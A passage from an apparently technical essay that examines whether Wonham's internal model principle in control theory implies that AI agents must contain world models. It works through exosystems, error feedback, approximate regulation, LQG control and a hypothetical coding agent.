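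The theorem then gives $\alpha_C(j) = j + 1$. This is the target's own law, and anyone who knows the pursuer's position can work out the target's position now and at any later step. The pursuer gets on target by waiting, but the model does not include this, because $\alpha_C$ describes only what happens once the error is zero.

Suppose the target also alternates between red and blue at each step, with no effect on the pursuer. "Square 4, red" and "square 4, blue" lead to the same sequence of pursuer positions for ever, so detectability fails, and the pursuer's position does not reveal the colour. Wonham replaces the exosystem with its observable part, which here means ignoring colour, and the theorem then applies. *The Internal Model Principle* likewise treats detectability as a rule for labelling states, under which two states count as different only if they eventually affect the controller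 differently. The model therefore includes only features of the outside world that affect what the controller does.

Wonham defines error feedback in terms of which controller states follow which, not how the parts connect. A pursuer that watched the target at every step and copied its move would also satisfy the condition, although it is less clear that such a pursuer contains a model.

### Error feedback from parameter changes

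Wonham's second assertion derives error feedback from robustness instead of assuming it. The exosystem, the plant and the controller each depend on parameters, and internal stability, perfect regulation and detectability must hold for every combination of parameter values. Wonham adds a condition he calls *rich parameter perturbation*: as the parameters of the exosystem and the plant vary, the settled system must be able to pair a given controller state with every possible exosystem state and every possible plant state.

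The controller's next state is $f(e, p, c)$, where $e$, $p$ and $c$ are the present states of the exosystem, plant and controller. In Wonham's setup, changing the parameters of the exosystem and the plant changes $e$ and $p$ but not $c$ or the controller's next state. If $e$ and $p$ can take every value while $f(e, p, c)$ stays the same, then $f$ does not depend on them. The controller's next state then depends only on $c$. This condition is error feedback, which the earlier proof shows implies an internal model.

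This condition is demanding because the changes must cover every plant state, whereas the linear theorem requires only small changes in the plant. The exosystem's law again stays fixed, because changing the exosystem's parameters only moves it to another path under the same law. In the heating example, that could mean a colder spell or a daily cycle that peaks at a different hour, but not a cycle with a new period. Agents trained in many environments also have to cope with variation, but Wonham's assertion requires perfect regulation in every case.

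### What the controller models

These theorems establish that the controller contains a model of the generator, the law that produces the outside signals, but it need not contain a model of the plant. The same integrator holds the room at its setting whether $b$ is 0.5 or 2, so one could not learn the heater's strength from the integrator's equation. The controller must suit the plant well enough to keep the loop stable, but in the room that requires only the right sign. Nonlinear plants are a partial exception, because they help determine which signals the controller has to generate.

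The internal model also does not represent the physical source of the signals. A steady frost, a window left open and a constant draught under the door all satisfy $w' = 0$, so the integrator treats them alike. A 24-hour oscillator would cancel a daily cycle whether it came from the sun or from a neighbouring bakery's ovens. Baltieri and colleagues note that Wonham called the environment a "convenient fiction", which stands in for whatever disturbances the controller has to offset.

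Such a model can be very simple, as in the bacterium *E. coli*. It swims towards higher concentrations of nutrients, and to detect a change it has to ignore the steady background level. In their review of internal models in biology, Bin and colleagues explain that the activity of a signalling protein returns to normal under any constant concentration, and the bacterium then moves at random. Chemical tags on a receptor accumulate the deviation of the protein's activity from its normal level, so they act as an integrator. By the principle's standard, the bacterium contains an internal model of constant concentrations.

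A cell has no clear boundary between plant and controller, so Eduardo Sontag proved a version of the internal model principle that requires neither that boundary nor robustness. It instead requires the output to react to sudden changes in the input, which rules out systems whose output never changes.

Wonham opens his note by quoting the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who thought that an internal model of reality lets us predict events before they occur, and Mark Twain's riverboat mentor, who taught Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head. But Wonham ends by granting that the principle is only a "primitive" kind of intelligence, and he leaves adaptation, learning and real problem-solving as open questions.

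Conant and Ashby related a regulator's responses to the state of the system it regulates, whereas the internal model principle relates a controller's dynamics to signals from outside that system. The principle therefore doesn't establish premise 1 of the argument about AI either. If the checkout agent met all of Wonham's conditions, it would contain a copy of the law governing the owner's changing requirements and the provider's updates, but it would not necessarily have a model of the shop's code or be able to predict what its own edits would do.

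## Whether an agent's world is an exosystem

Each exosystem described so far follows laws that neither chance nor the controller can influence, and a finite list of numbers or states describes it completely. The daily weather cycle fits this description well enough for a thermostat. The checkout agent works among files, colleagues, customers and other companies' computers, most of which do not fit this description.

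### What the agent can affect

Baltieri and colleagues write the setup as three rules:

$$e_{t+1} = f_E(e_t), \qquad p_{t+1} = f_P(p_t, e_t, c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = f_C(c_t, p_t),$$

where $e_t$, $p_t$ and $c_t$ are the states of the exosystem, plant and controller at step $t$. The plant responds to everything, but the exosystem responds only to itself. If the controller can change some part of its surroundings, even indirectly, that part belongs to the plant. The table sorts the checkout agent's surroundings in this way.

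| Part of the surroundings | The agent's influence on it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's code and test results | Its edits change them | Plant |
| Colleagues editing the same files | They work around its edits | Plant |
| The shop's owner | The owner reads its progress reports and revises the requirements | Plant |
| Customers | They leave if it breaks the checkout page | Plant |
| The payment provider's timetable for interface updates | None | Exosystem |
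| The time and date | None | Exosystem |

The obvious candidates for an exosystem were the owner, the colleagues and the payment provider. Only the payment provider still qualifies, and only if the shop is too small a customer to affect the provider's plans.

The internal model principle concerns only the exosystem's law, so it covers less of the world when the agent can affect more of it. If the agent could affect everything around it, the exosystem would have a single state that never changes. Wonham's internal stability condition allows one settled state of the whole system for each exosystem state, so the whole system would have to come to rest. With a coding agent, this might happen once every test passes and nobody touches the code again. The theorem would then imply only that the controller has a state it stays in, which is a model with no content.

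This is a problem for an argument about highly capable agents, because they can affect more of their surroundings than a thermostat can. The forum essay describes a superintelligent security robot that models the ways intruders might try to fool it. Such intruders will watch the robot and respond to what it does, so they belong to its plant, and the internal model principle does not imply that the robot models them.

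If an agent can affect its environment, no description of the environment alone, however detailed, will give a law for how it changes. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) includes a minimal example. The environment has a hidden state, which is 0 or 1. One of the agent's actions keeps the state as it is, and the other resets it by a fair coin toss. The probability that the state changes depends on the action, so only the agent and the environment together have a law of their own.

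One could therefore ask for a model of this joint system instead, but two results that drop the exosystem reach weaker conclusions. Baltieri and colleagues' more general theorem shows that a successful controller that follows its own law while on target models the whole settled system. But the theorem allows the model to merge any number of the system's states into one, so a controller that never changes state would count as a model of any system it belonged to. Ruffini also avoids dividing the world into an exosystem and a plant, but the result concerns how much information the regulator and the world share, and doesn't show that the regulator copies any of the world's dynamics.

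Groups of controllers are a partial exception. *How network perturbations distort agreement trajectories in LTI multi-agent systems* (2026) discusses linear systems that have to agree on a common motion, with no outside signal to follow. By an established theorem, these systems can synchronise if and only if they all contain a common internal model. So an internal model can be necessary without an exosystem, but each member then models the group's own motion. The theorem also applies only to linear systems that reach exact agreement, so it would not cover a team of coding agents.

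### Worlds larger than the controller

In Wonham's version, different exosystem states always come with different controller states, so the controller needs at least as many states as the exosystem. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) points out that the internal model in the linear theorem also grows with the number of components in the outside signals and the number of regulated quantities. Steady cold takes one variable, and daily, weekly and yearly cycles take two each, for a total of seven, so a controller for three rooms would need 21 variables for its internal model alone. Each added component also makes it harder to keep the controller's response fast.

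No agent can have a separate state for every state of a world that contains computers as large as its own. If a language-model agent's context window holds 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that the network processes), and each token is one of 100,000 possibilities, the window has $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents. A one-gigabyte database has about $10^{2{,}400{,}000{,}000}$. The agent could gain more states by keeping notes on a disk, but the outside world also contains many disks.

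If a controller has too few states, at least one of the theorem's conditions must be false, so the controller does not refute the theorem. If it regulates perfectly, and internal stability and error feedback hold, the false condition is detectability. The theorem then applies only after we merge the outside states that the controller does not distinguish, as with the red and blue target.

### A 12-state cycle and a two-state controller

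Suppose a clock runs from hour 0 to hour 11 and then starts again, and a valve has to be open in odd hours and closed in even ones. The controller has only two states, open (1) and closed (0), and the valve follows them. If the valve is in the right position, the controller changes state at the next hour. If not, it waits. With $w$ for the hour and $c$ for the controller's state,

$$\alpha(w,c) = \begin{cases} (w+1,\; 1-c) & \text{if } c = w \bmod 2,\\ (w+1,\; c) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

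If the valve starts in the wrong position, it stays still while the hour changes from odd to even or from even to odd. That makes its position right an hour after the start, and the valve is always in the right position from then on.

The whole system therefore settles into 12 on-target states, one for each hour. Error feedback holds, since on target the controller's next state is always $1-c$, but detectability fails because hours 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 all lead to the same alternating sequence, starting with closed, then open.

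Merging the hours that the controller does not distinguish leaves an exosystem with two alternating states, even and odd. All four conditions now hold, and the theorem implies that the controller contains a faithful copy of this two-state system. The controller's state determines whether any later hour will be odd or even, but not which of the six hours of that parity it will be. Identifying the hour takes $\log_2 12 \approx 3.58$ bits, and the controller's state provides one bit.

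The argument that the copy is faithful is circular, because we merged the outside states until they matched the controller's distinctions and then concluded that they match. Enough merging would produce a faithful copy for any controller, so we can't infer from the copy's faithfulness how much of the outside world a controller must represent.

The task still sets a minimum number of controller states. While the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its current state, so it can produce a pattern that repeats every $n$ hours only if it has at least $n$ states. The valve's correct pattern repeats every two hours, so two states are enough. If the valve had to open only at hour 0, the pattern would repeat every 12 hours and the controller would need at least 12 states. The pursuer on the ring likewise needed 12 because it had to be on exactly the same square as its target.

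Giving the valve's controller extra states would not produce a better model. Suppose it counts from 0 to 11 and opens the valve at odd counts, waiting a step whenever the valve is in the wrong position. If its count starts two hours ahead of the clock, the valve still opens at the right times, so the controller never waits and its count stays two hours ahead. You couldn't tell the hour from the count without knowing how far off it started. The controller also fails Wonham's internal stability condition, because the same hour can occur with six different counts.

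The size of the model the theorem guarantees therefore depends on what the task requires, not on how complicated the world is. People who cite the theorem in discussions of AI usually argue from the complexity of the agent's world. To argue for a rich world model, they would mainly need to show that the agent's task forces it to make many distinctions.

### How far control theorists have relaxed the condition

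Control theorists have extended the theory well beyond the linear exosystems of the 1970s. In *Nonlinear Internal Models for Output Regulation*, Byrnes and Isidori allow the exosystem to follow a nonlinear law $w' = s(w)$. They make three assumptions for a standard class of nonlinear plants.

- The exosystem stays within a bounded region and keeps returning close to its earlier states.
- The rest of the plant stays bounded when the error is zero.
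- The input $\varphi(t)$ that holds the error at zero satisfies an equation of finite order,

$$\varphi^{(d)} + f(\varphi, \varphi^{(1)}, \dots, \varphi^{(d-1)}) = 0,$$

where $\varphi^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative of $\varphi$. This means that the input's present value and its first $d-1$ derivatives determine how it continues. Earlier work had required $f$ to be linear.

Byrnes and Isidori then construct a controller with a $d$-variable internal model that brings the error below any chosen bound, and to zero if the plant's remaining motion settles fast enough. This shows that an internal model is sufficient for regulation, but the argument about AI requires it to be necessary.

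Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* proves a converse for nonlinear systems with one input and one output. This version of the principle works for bacteria and needs no boundary between plant and controller. Sontag assumes that the system stays bounded and its output goes to zero for every signal the exosystem can produce and from every starting state. The output must also react to sudden changes in the input, which requires some $r$ such that the input directly affects the output's $r$-th derivative in every state, but no lower derivative. Sontag also assumes two technical conditions that every linear system satisfies.

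Under these assumptions, one can rewrite the system as two connected parts. One part receives only the output, and when the output is zero it can generate every signal that the exosystem can. That part is a real internal model, but Sontag also assumes that the exosystem is *Poisson-stable*, which means that from any state it keeps returning arbitrarily close to that state. The weather may roughly do this, but a payment provider that permanently retires its old interface does not, and neither does anything else that happens only once during a job.

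Other results allow infinitely many dimensions. *Repetitive control* deals with signals that repeat with a known period but may have any shape. Such a signal is a sum of sine waves, one for each multiple of its basic frequency, so an exact internal model may need infinitely many oscillators. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2021), in *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems*, study what a finite number can achieve. They assume that everything outside the controller repeats with the same period and that, when the error is zero, the rest of the plant settles by itself. The remaining error then contains none of the frequencies that the oscillators cover, and its size over a period is inversely proportional to their number. With infinitely many oscillators, the error goes to zero.

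The controller's designer needs to know only the period of the signals, not the law that generates them. An internal model built for a 24-hour period therefore covers anything that repeats daily, whether it is weather, traffic or shop orders. But the model depends heavily on the period. *Discrete-Time Output-Feedback Robust Repetitive Control for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2014) cites a finding for linear systems that changing the period by 1.5%, or about 22 minutes in a day, reduces the internal model's gain from infinity to 10. *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) presents internal models for signals that never repeat, such as $\sin(t^{3/2})$, which oscillates faster and faster.

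In *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014) consider linear exosystems with infinitely many frequencies. They prove that a controller regulates robustly if and only if it contains an internal model, meaning one copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each regulated output. The plant can also be infinite-dimensional, like a metal rod whose temperature varies along its length. They assume that the number of regulated outputs is finite, that the controller stabilises the loop and that certain equations for the settled motion have a solution.

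An exosystem with infinitely many frequencies requires an infinite-dimensional controller. Paunonen and Pohjolainen add that deviations in such a system usually cannot decay exponentially, which makes it hard to stabilise. A computer with finite memory can only approximate such a controller, and the theorem does not cover the approximation because it is about exact regulation.

Bin, Astolfi and Marconi show that, for some plants, no smooth controller with finitely many variables can regulate exactly under every small continuous distortion of the plant. This holds even when the exosystem is a single sine wave of known frequency whose law never changes. In their example, the plant is $x' = w_1 + u$, where $w_1$ is the wave and $u$ the controller's input. A small distortion adds a term $q(w)$, which can contain any combination of multiples of the wave's frequency. To generate every combination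 of the first $N$ multiples and a constant, a smooth system needs at least $2N+1$ variables. A controller with 19 variables, together with the exosystem's two, has 21 and can handle at most 10 multiples. An arbitrarily small distortion with 11 multiples can therefore prevent exact regulation, and the same argument applies to a controller with any finite number of variables.

In such cases, if the loop stays stable and the system settles into a periodic motion, an internal model with a given set of frequencies still removes those frequencies from the error, even when the plant is nonlinear and distorted. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi leave open whether discontinuous or infinite-dimensional controllers could regulate exactly. Their negative result does not apply directly to a coding agent, which issues separate commands and is not a smooth controller, but it does show that robust perfect regulation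 can be impossible even when the exosystem is simple and fully known.

Control theorists have extended the theory to nonlinear, infinite-dimensional and even non-repeating exosystems, but none of these extensions allows the controller to affect the exosystem. They also usually assume that the designer knows the exosystem's law. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) calls this assumption standard, and it matters more for learned controllers.

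### Random sources

The pursuer on the ring kept up with its target because the target moved one square at every step. Suppose instead that the target tosses a fair coin at each step and moves only on heads. While the pursuer is on target, its next position may depend only on its present one, so from any given square it must either always move or always wait. Either choice is wrong half the time, so its chance of staying on target for ten steps is $1/1{,}024$. Letting the pursuer toss its own coin would not help, since two independent coins agree only half the time.

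More generally, a system that follows a deterministic law without input cannot reproduce a random sequence. If the outside source is random, an agent must either receive each outcome as input or accept some error. *Output Regulation of Linear Stochastic Systems* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for linear systems disturbed by Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter. Solving the equations for exact regulation requires access to the jitter, so such a controller succeeds by receiving the noise rather than by containing a model of it. A pursuer that only had to stay near its target could react to each toss, but this conflicts with error feedback, which the next section discusses.

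Some sources that look random are deterministic. A program that generates test orders from a fixed formula and a starting number is an exosystem, however random its output looks, and an agent could in principle contain a copy of it. A coin toss is arguably deterministic too, since its result depends on the exact speed and angle of the throw. But a deterministic description of coins, customers or network delays would have to include a vast number of physical details. The controller would need at least as many states as this description, which is far too many for an agent to contain.

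People who expect AI agents to have world models usually mean models that give probabilities, such as the odds of heads or the likely number of orders on a Friday. An agent can have such a model without predicting each outcome. Wonham's theorem is about copying a sequence of states, so it does not imply anything about whether an agent represents probabilities.

### Clocks, physics and fixed programs

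The best reply is to accept most of these objections and apply the principle only to the parts of the world that do behave as exosystems. The agent's actions don't affect clocks, tides or published timetables, and many computer programs run on a fixed schedule. If agents have to regulate against such things, perhaps they must at least contain models of them.

Suppose the checkout agent's next job is to keep the shop's pages loading in exactly one second by adjusting how much computing power the site uses. Every night at 2 a.m., an automatic backup slows the database for an hour. The backup follows its own schedule, which the agent cannot change. If the other conditions also held, the agent would have to contain something that follows the same daily schedule, as the heating controller contained a 24-hour oscillator. That would be a substantive, testable claim about the agent's internal dynamics.

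But we cannot pick out the backup and ignore everything else. Internal stability requires the number of customers on the site, the state of the code and the owner's wishes to be the same every time the backup reaches a given point in its schedule, so a single unpredictable customer would break the condition.

The agent also might not need to keep time itself. If the harness puts the current time into every prompt, the agent can use it to tell whether the backup is running. The agent's next state then depends on the clock even when it is on target, so the assumption of error feedback fails and the theorem no longer applies. The agent might still have an internal clock, but its success would not prove that it does.

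Physics and fixed programs also fit the reply less well than clocks do. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, follows fixed rules, but its output depends on the code the agent gives it. The laws of motion are fixed too, but where a box ends up depends on how hard a robot pushes it. An exosystem must follow a fixed law and also take no input from the agent, and much of what an agent would want to predict about compilers and boxes is how they respond to input.

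This limits how much the reply can establish. Even a perfect copy of every exosystem around the checkout agent would leave out the effects of the agent's own actions, which a world model is supposed to predict. The shop's owner could use such a copy to predict when the next backup will run, but not what will happen to half-completed orders if the agent switches payment providers at noon.

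## Whether an open-ended agent regulates anything

Even if an agent's surroundings include a suitable exosystem, the internal model principle applies only if the agent also has a suitable goal. The whole system must reach a set of good states from any starting point and stay there, and the controller must need no outside input once the system is in that set.

The set of good states can change over time. Baltieri and colleagues define a target state as a combination of a plant state and an environment state, so "20 degrees by day and 16 at night" is a single target. One could try to describe all of an agent's work this way, with Monday's good states being those in which the checkout uses the new payment provider and Tuesday's being those in which the sales report is correct. But the list of jobs would then have to belong to the exosystem, and a shop owner usually chooses Tuesday's job after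 seeing how Monday's went.

Other goals, such as increasing revenue, have no natural good set, because more is always better. We could invent one by counting every state in which the shop is solvent as good. The agent might easily stay in that set, but Wonham's version requires error feedback throughout it, so the agent would have to ignore everything that happened to the shop short of insolvency.

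### What exactness adds

Of the three controllers for one room, the proportional thermostat had no internal model and left an error of 1%. Suppose the weather's effect $d$ may vary in any way but never exceeds $D$ in size. The room's equation then implies that in the long run

$$|y| \le \frac{D}{1 + bK}.$$

With $D = 10$ and $b = 1$, a gain of 999 keeps the room within a hundredth of a degree of its setting, whether the weather is a steady frost, follows a daily cycle or depends on coin tosses. The thermostat has no internal state that could copy the weather's law, and it is ruled out only if the error must be exactly zero.

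Control engineers have turned this idea into a general method, which *Funnel control* (2023) surveys. The engineer chooses a band around the target, and the controller reacts more strongly as the error approaches the band's edge. For a band of half a degree either side of the setting, a simple version is

$$u = -\frac{w}{1 - w^2}, \qquad w = \frac{y}{0.5}.$$

With $b = 1$ and $d = -10$, the room settles 0.47 degrees below its setting. If the cold becomes five times as severe, the room settles 0.495 degrees below, provided the heater is powerful enough. The general theorem covers a broad class of nonlinear plants whose exact equations the engineer doesn't know.

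The survey discusses the apparent conflict with the internal model principle. Keeping the error within a band of fixed width guarantees only approximate tracking, which the principle does not cover. If the band narrows to zero over time, the controller can track its target exactly without an internal model, but this regulation is not robust because arbitrarily small disturbances can push the error outside the band.

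An internal model can be useful even where it isn't necessary. In *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models*, Berger, Hackl and Trenn (2023) point out that under funnel control the error often stays near the edge of the band, which keeps the gain high and makes the controller sensitive to noise. They add an internal model of the reference signal, which makes the error go to zero for a class of linear systems.

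### Theorems about approximate regulation

Perhaps approximate regulation requires an approximate internal model. For the room, we can work out what it does require. Suppose $d$ is a wave of size $D$ and angular frequency $\omega$, and let $G$ be the factor by which a linear controller amplifies an error at that frequency. To keep the error no larger than $\varepsilon$, the controller needs

$$G \ge \frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{D}{\varepsilon} - \sqrt{1+\omega^2}\right).$$

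For a daily cycle with $D = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, the required gain is about 99. An oscillator with a 24-hour period meets the requirement for every $\varepsilon$, because its gain at that frequency is infinite. But a plain thermostat with a gain of 99 also meets it for this $\varepsilon$. The controller would have to resemble an oscillator only if we also limited its response at other frequencies, perhaps to reduce the effect of sensor noise. A controller that amplifies errors with a 24-hour period a hundredfold and barely responds to errors at other frequencies must be tuned to 24 hours.

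Control theorists have mostly studied the converse, whether an approximate model is enough to keep the error small. *Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026) covers plants for which no finite internal model can regulate exactly and robustly. It constructs an approximate model by truncating an infinite series and bounds the remainder. In *Output Regulation by Postprocessing Internal Models* (2021), the bound on the final error depends on how well the designer chooses the internal model. Neither result shows that a controller with a small error must contain an approximate model.

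Ruffini does try to prove a necessity theorem that allows errors. It measures the complexity of a record of outcomes by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Let $\Delta$ be the number of bits by which the regulator $R$ reduces this complexity, and let $M$ be the number of bits that knowing $R$ saves in describing the world $W$. Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable, with each extra bit halving the probability. After we observe the outcomes $x$, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator satisfies

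$$\Pr(W,R \mid x) \le c\,2^{M-\Delta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. An ordinary on/off thermostat, which lets the temperature cycle within a narrow range, has no integrator and never regulates exactly. Ruffini still counts it as containing a highly compressed model of the room and the weather.

Ruffini then concludes that $M$ is unlikely to be much smaller than $\Delta$, and that the probability of a shortfall of at least $k$ bits is at most a constant times $2^{-k}$. This does not follow from the first bound, and a regulator can in fact simplify a machine's output greatly while containing almost no information about the machine. For example, a machine might store a million random bits and print them unless someone holds down a mute switch, which makes it print zeros. A regulator that always holds down the switch simplifies the output by about a million bits, but its own program is very short,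 so it can share only a few bits of information with the machine. The first bound still holds, because any particular machine of this kind is extremely improbable, but there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ such machines, and together they are not improbable.

### Noise inside a tolerance band

Allowing some error also creates a problem for the error feedback condition. Baltieri and colleagues object that a controller that works in noise and is allowed some margin around its target has to respond to the noise to stay within that margin. It therefore needs outside input even while on target.

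The pursuer on the ring shows how this happens. Suppose the target moves only when a coin lands heads. Any pursuer that must stay on exactly the same square without watching the target soon loses it. But suppose the pursuer also counts as on target when it is one square behind, and it can look at the target at each step. If it waits when they share a square and moves forward when it is one behind, it never falls more than one square behind, however the coin lands.

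This pursuer violates error feedback. From square 4, it stays put if the target is also on square 4 and moves to square 5 if the target is there. Both starting states count as on target and have the same pursuer position, but they lead to different pursuer positions. We can always infer the target's position to within one square from the pursuer's, but the pursuer contains no model of the coin. The checkout agent works similarly when it reads the latest test results and decides what to edit.

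*Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) describes exact internal models as unrealistic in most practical environments, because their parameters would have to match the outside world exactly. It suggests regulating events, such as the moments when a pendulum passes its lowest point, instead of the pendulum's whole path. In a neuroscience experiment described in the paper, researchers stimulated the same neuron 25 times. Under a constant current, the timing of its spikes soon varied from trial to trial. When the researchers repeated the same irregular current each time, the spikes came at nearly the same moments. The neuron thus depended on its input for reliable timing, unlike a controller that needs no input while it is on target.

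A passing test is also an event in this sense, since many versions of the code can pass it. Event regulation may therefore describe software agents better than the classical theory does. But Sepulchre and colleagues say no theory of event regulation exists yet, so there is no theorem about what such a regulator must contain.

### Two copies with different histories

Baltieri and colleagues find it hard to motivate the condition that each environment state occurs with only one settled state of the whole system.

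Suppose two identical shops each use a copy of the checkout agent and the same payment provider. One copy puts the provider's settings in a new file, the other adds them to an old one, and both copies keep notes on what they did. Months later, every test passes in both shops. The provider is in the same state for both, but the code and the notes still differ and always will. The same environment state therefore occurs with two different settled states of the whole system.

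Such differences can affect later work. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues gave agents the same maintenance tasks from two starting points: human developers' code for the earlier tasks and the agent's own code for them. Across 1,996 paired tasks, agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed hidden tests from earlier tasks. The disadvantage disappeared where the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the new task still needed doing. Many of these systems had not settled into a good state, so the experiment doesn't test Wonham's condition directly, but it shows that an agent's past choices can remain in its plant across tasks.

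Without this one-to-one condition, the theorem implies only a model of the whole settled system, which can be much less informative than a model of the environment alone. Suppose that, while all tests pass, each copy of the agent works through its own fixed checklist, one item a night, and starts again at the end. If we know which item a copy has reached, we can predict which comes next, so its state counts as a model of the whole system. But the two copies may reach item 3 on different nights. If we knew only that an agent was on item 3, we would learn nothing about the date or the payment provider.

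### Getting back from bad states

The conclusion of Wonham's theorem applies only to the internal states a controller uses to keep a system in its target states. *The Internal Model Principle* points out that the controller might use a different set of internal states to bring the system there.

This omission may not matter much for a thermostat that spends most of the winter near its setting, but the checkout agent spends almost its whole job off target, with some test failing from its first few edits until nearly the last. A model restricted to good states would describe the shop after the migration, but not which edit would repair a failing test. An agent that can recover from mistakes needs to respond well in the states the theorem leaves out.

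The theorem assumes that the system reaches the good set from any starting point, but this does not require a model, because the theorem sets no deadline. An agent could try every possible version of the checkout code in alphabetical order and stop at the first one that passes all the tests. If any version can pass, this agent will find one and keep it without understanding any of the code, though the search might take longer than the age of the universe. A competent programmer differs from this agent mainly in speed, which the theorem's conditions do not include.

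### Keeping a test suite passing

An open-ended agent may still regulate particular things as part of its work. A promising example is keeping a set of tests passing, where the list of failures is the error.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such a loop. An architect agent examines the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a programmer agent changes the code to meet them, and the loop repeats up to 20 times. Each of the 100 tasks covers part of a real project's history, 233 days on average. The loop resembles textbook error feedback because the architect has nothing to request once every test passes.

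The agents were much worse at staying on target. Chen and colleagues call it a regression when a test that used to pass starts to fail. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two avoided them in more than half. For 12 of the models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. Newer models always scored higher on the benchmark's overall measure than older ones from the same company, so today's best agents may well regress less often.

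Suppose an agent eventually passes every test and never causes a regression. The benchmark's final tests are fixed, so the outside signal is constant, and an agent that stops once the tests pass would satisfy the theorem. The theorem implies a model with any content only if something outside the agent keeps changing.

In a real company, colleagues keep changing the code. If one of their changes breaks a test, the system has left the good set, and regulation is no longer perfect. If we allowed the agent an hour to repair each failure and counted the system as on target in the meantime, the agent would have to respond to failures while on target, so error feedback would fail, as it did for the pursuer with a tolerance of one square.

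Some subtasks might avoid both problems. One example is keeping pages fast despite a nightly backup, if everything else also repeats daily and the agent can't read a clock. An agent that met the theorem's conditions in many such subtasks would have many small models, each of one schedule, but the theorem doesn't imply that they form a single model of the shop.

### Optimal control under noise

Another classical result does without a target set and arrives at a model of the plant. *Linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control deals with a linear plant that the controller can observe only through noisy measurements. Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, write it as

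$$x' = Ax + Bu + w, \qquad y = Cx + v,$$

where $x$ is the plant's state, $u$ the controller's input to it and $y$ the measurement. Here $w$ and $v$ are random noise. The controller has to minimise the long-run average cost

$$J = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\int_0^T \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt,$$

in which $Q$ sets the price of deviations from zero and $R$ the price of control. The standard solution is

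$$\xi' = A\xi + Bu + L(y - C\xi), \qquad u = -K\xi.$$

The controller's internal state $\xi$ is a running estimate of $x$. The terms $A\xi + Bu$ predict how the plant will change, including the effect of the controller's input. The last term corrects the estimate in proportion to the difference between the measurement and its predicted value. This estimator, called a Kalman filter, is much closer to a world model than an integrator is, and it relies on continual input from outside.

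The controller needs an estimator because it can't observe the plant's full state. If it could, the best rule would be $u = -Kx$, which has no internal state. Under a quadratic cost, every deviation adds to the cost, and a more accurate estimate usually allows a lower average. A target set makes all good states equally good, so knowing exactly which one the plant is in may not help. The quadratic form also lets the controller use its estimate as if it were the true state. Zheng and colleagues add the standard assumptions that control and noise can reach every part of the plant's state, and that the measurements and the cost both eventually reflect every part.

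The optimal controller is unique only in how it responds to measurements. Its internal variables can be in any coordinates, so $\xi$ might hold sums and differences of the estimated quantities rather than the quantities themselves. Zheng and colleagues consider controllers with as many internal variables as the plant and no redundant ones. If no small change to such a controller's parameters would improve it to first order, it is optimal and must be the standard solution, up to a change of coordinates. Within that class, the structure is necessary as well as sufficient. But *Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2022) notes that a full-sized optimal controller can have redundant variables. A smaller controller then does equally well, so a full-sized copy of the plant is not always necessary.

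Even when the controller is built on a copy of the plant, the copy may be impossible to read off. Take a room with $x' = -x + u + w$ and $y = x + v$, where the weather noise has strength 3 and the sensor noise has strength 1, and let $Q = 3$ and $R = 1$. The optimal controller is

$$\xi' = -3\xi + y, \qquad u = -\xi.$$

The number $-3$ combines the room's heat loss with the gains $K$ and $L$, each of which contributes $-1$. A room that loses heat half as fast, with weather noise of strength 0.75 and $Q = 6$, has exactly the same optimal controller after we rescale $\xi$. Someone could not tell from the controller's equations which room it was designed for without also knowing the noise and the costs.

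The argument for an estimator also depends on requiring the controller to reach the exact minimum cost. In the first room, the optimal controller has an average cost of 4. Leaving the heating and cooling off costs 4.5, so a controller that only has to come within 13% of the minimum doesn't need to estimate anything.

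## Fixed controllers and learned ones

Every controller discussed so far has a fixed set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Baltieri and colleagues make this part of their definition of a system. An AI agent gets its rule from training and may keep learning while it runs. Wonham listed adaptation and learning among the issues his 2018 note left open.

### Running and training

While the checkout agent works, its weights stay the same. Its state, as a controller, is everything that carries over from one step to the next and can affect what it does. Most language models are *transformers*, networks that compute each new token from all the tokens in the context window. A transformer's activations don't need to count as part of the state, because the network could recompute them from the context. The state is therefore the context, any stored notes and anything else the harness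 tracks, including the state of the random-number generator if the model picks its tokens at random. The weights and the harness's code make up the update rule. A recurrent network passes some activations from each step to the next, so those would also be part of its state.

In the heating controller with a 24-hour oscillator, the period is part of the equations, and the state holds only the size and timing of the current cycle. An agent could divide its knowledge the same way, with a law in its weights and the current values in its context. But the context can also hold the law. If the agent reads that the backup starts at 2 a.m. every night and notes it down, the schedule becomes part of its state, and someone could remove it by deleting the note.

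A growing context is hard to reconcile with Wonham's conditions. Internal stability allows the whole system only one settled state for each exosystem state, but an agent that adds a line to its log at every step will have a longer log when the same exosystem state recurs. The harness would have to trim or summarise the context so that it contained exactly the same text each time. Test results also enter the context, which is compatible with error feedback only if the agent's present state already determines the next result whenever the agent is on target, as it does when the message is always "all tests passed".

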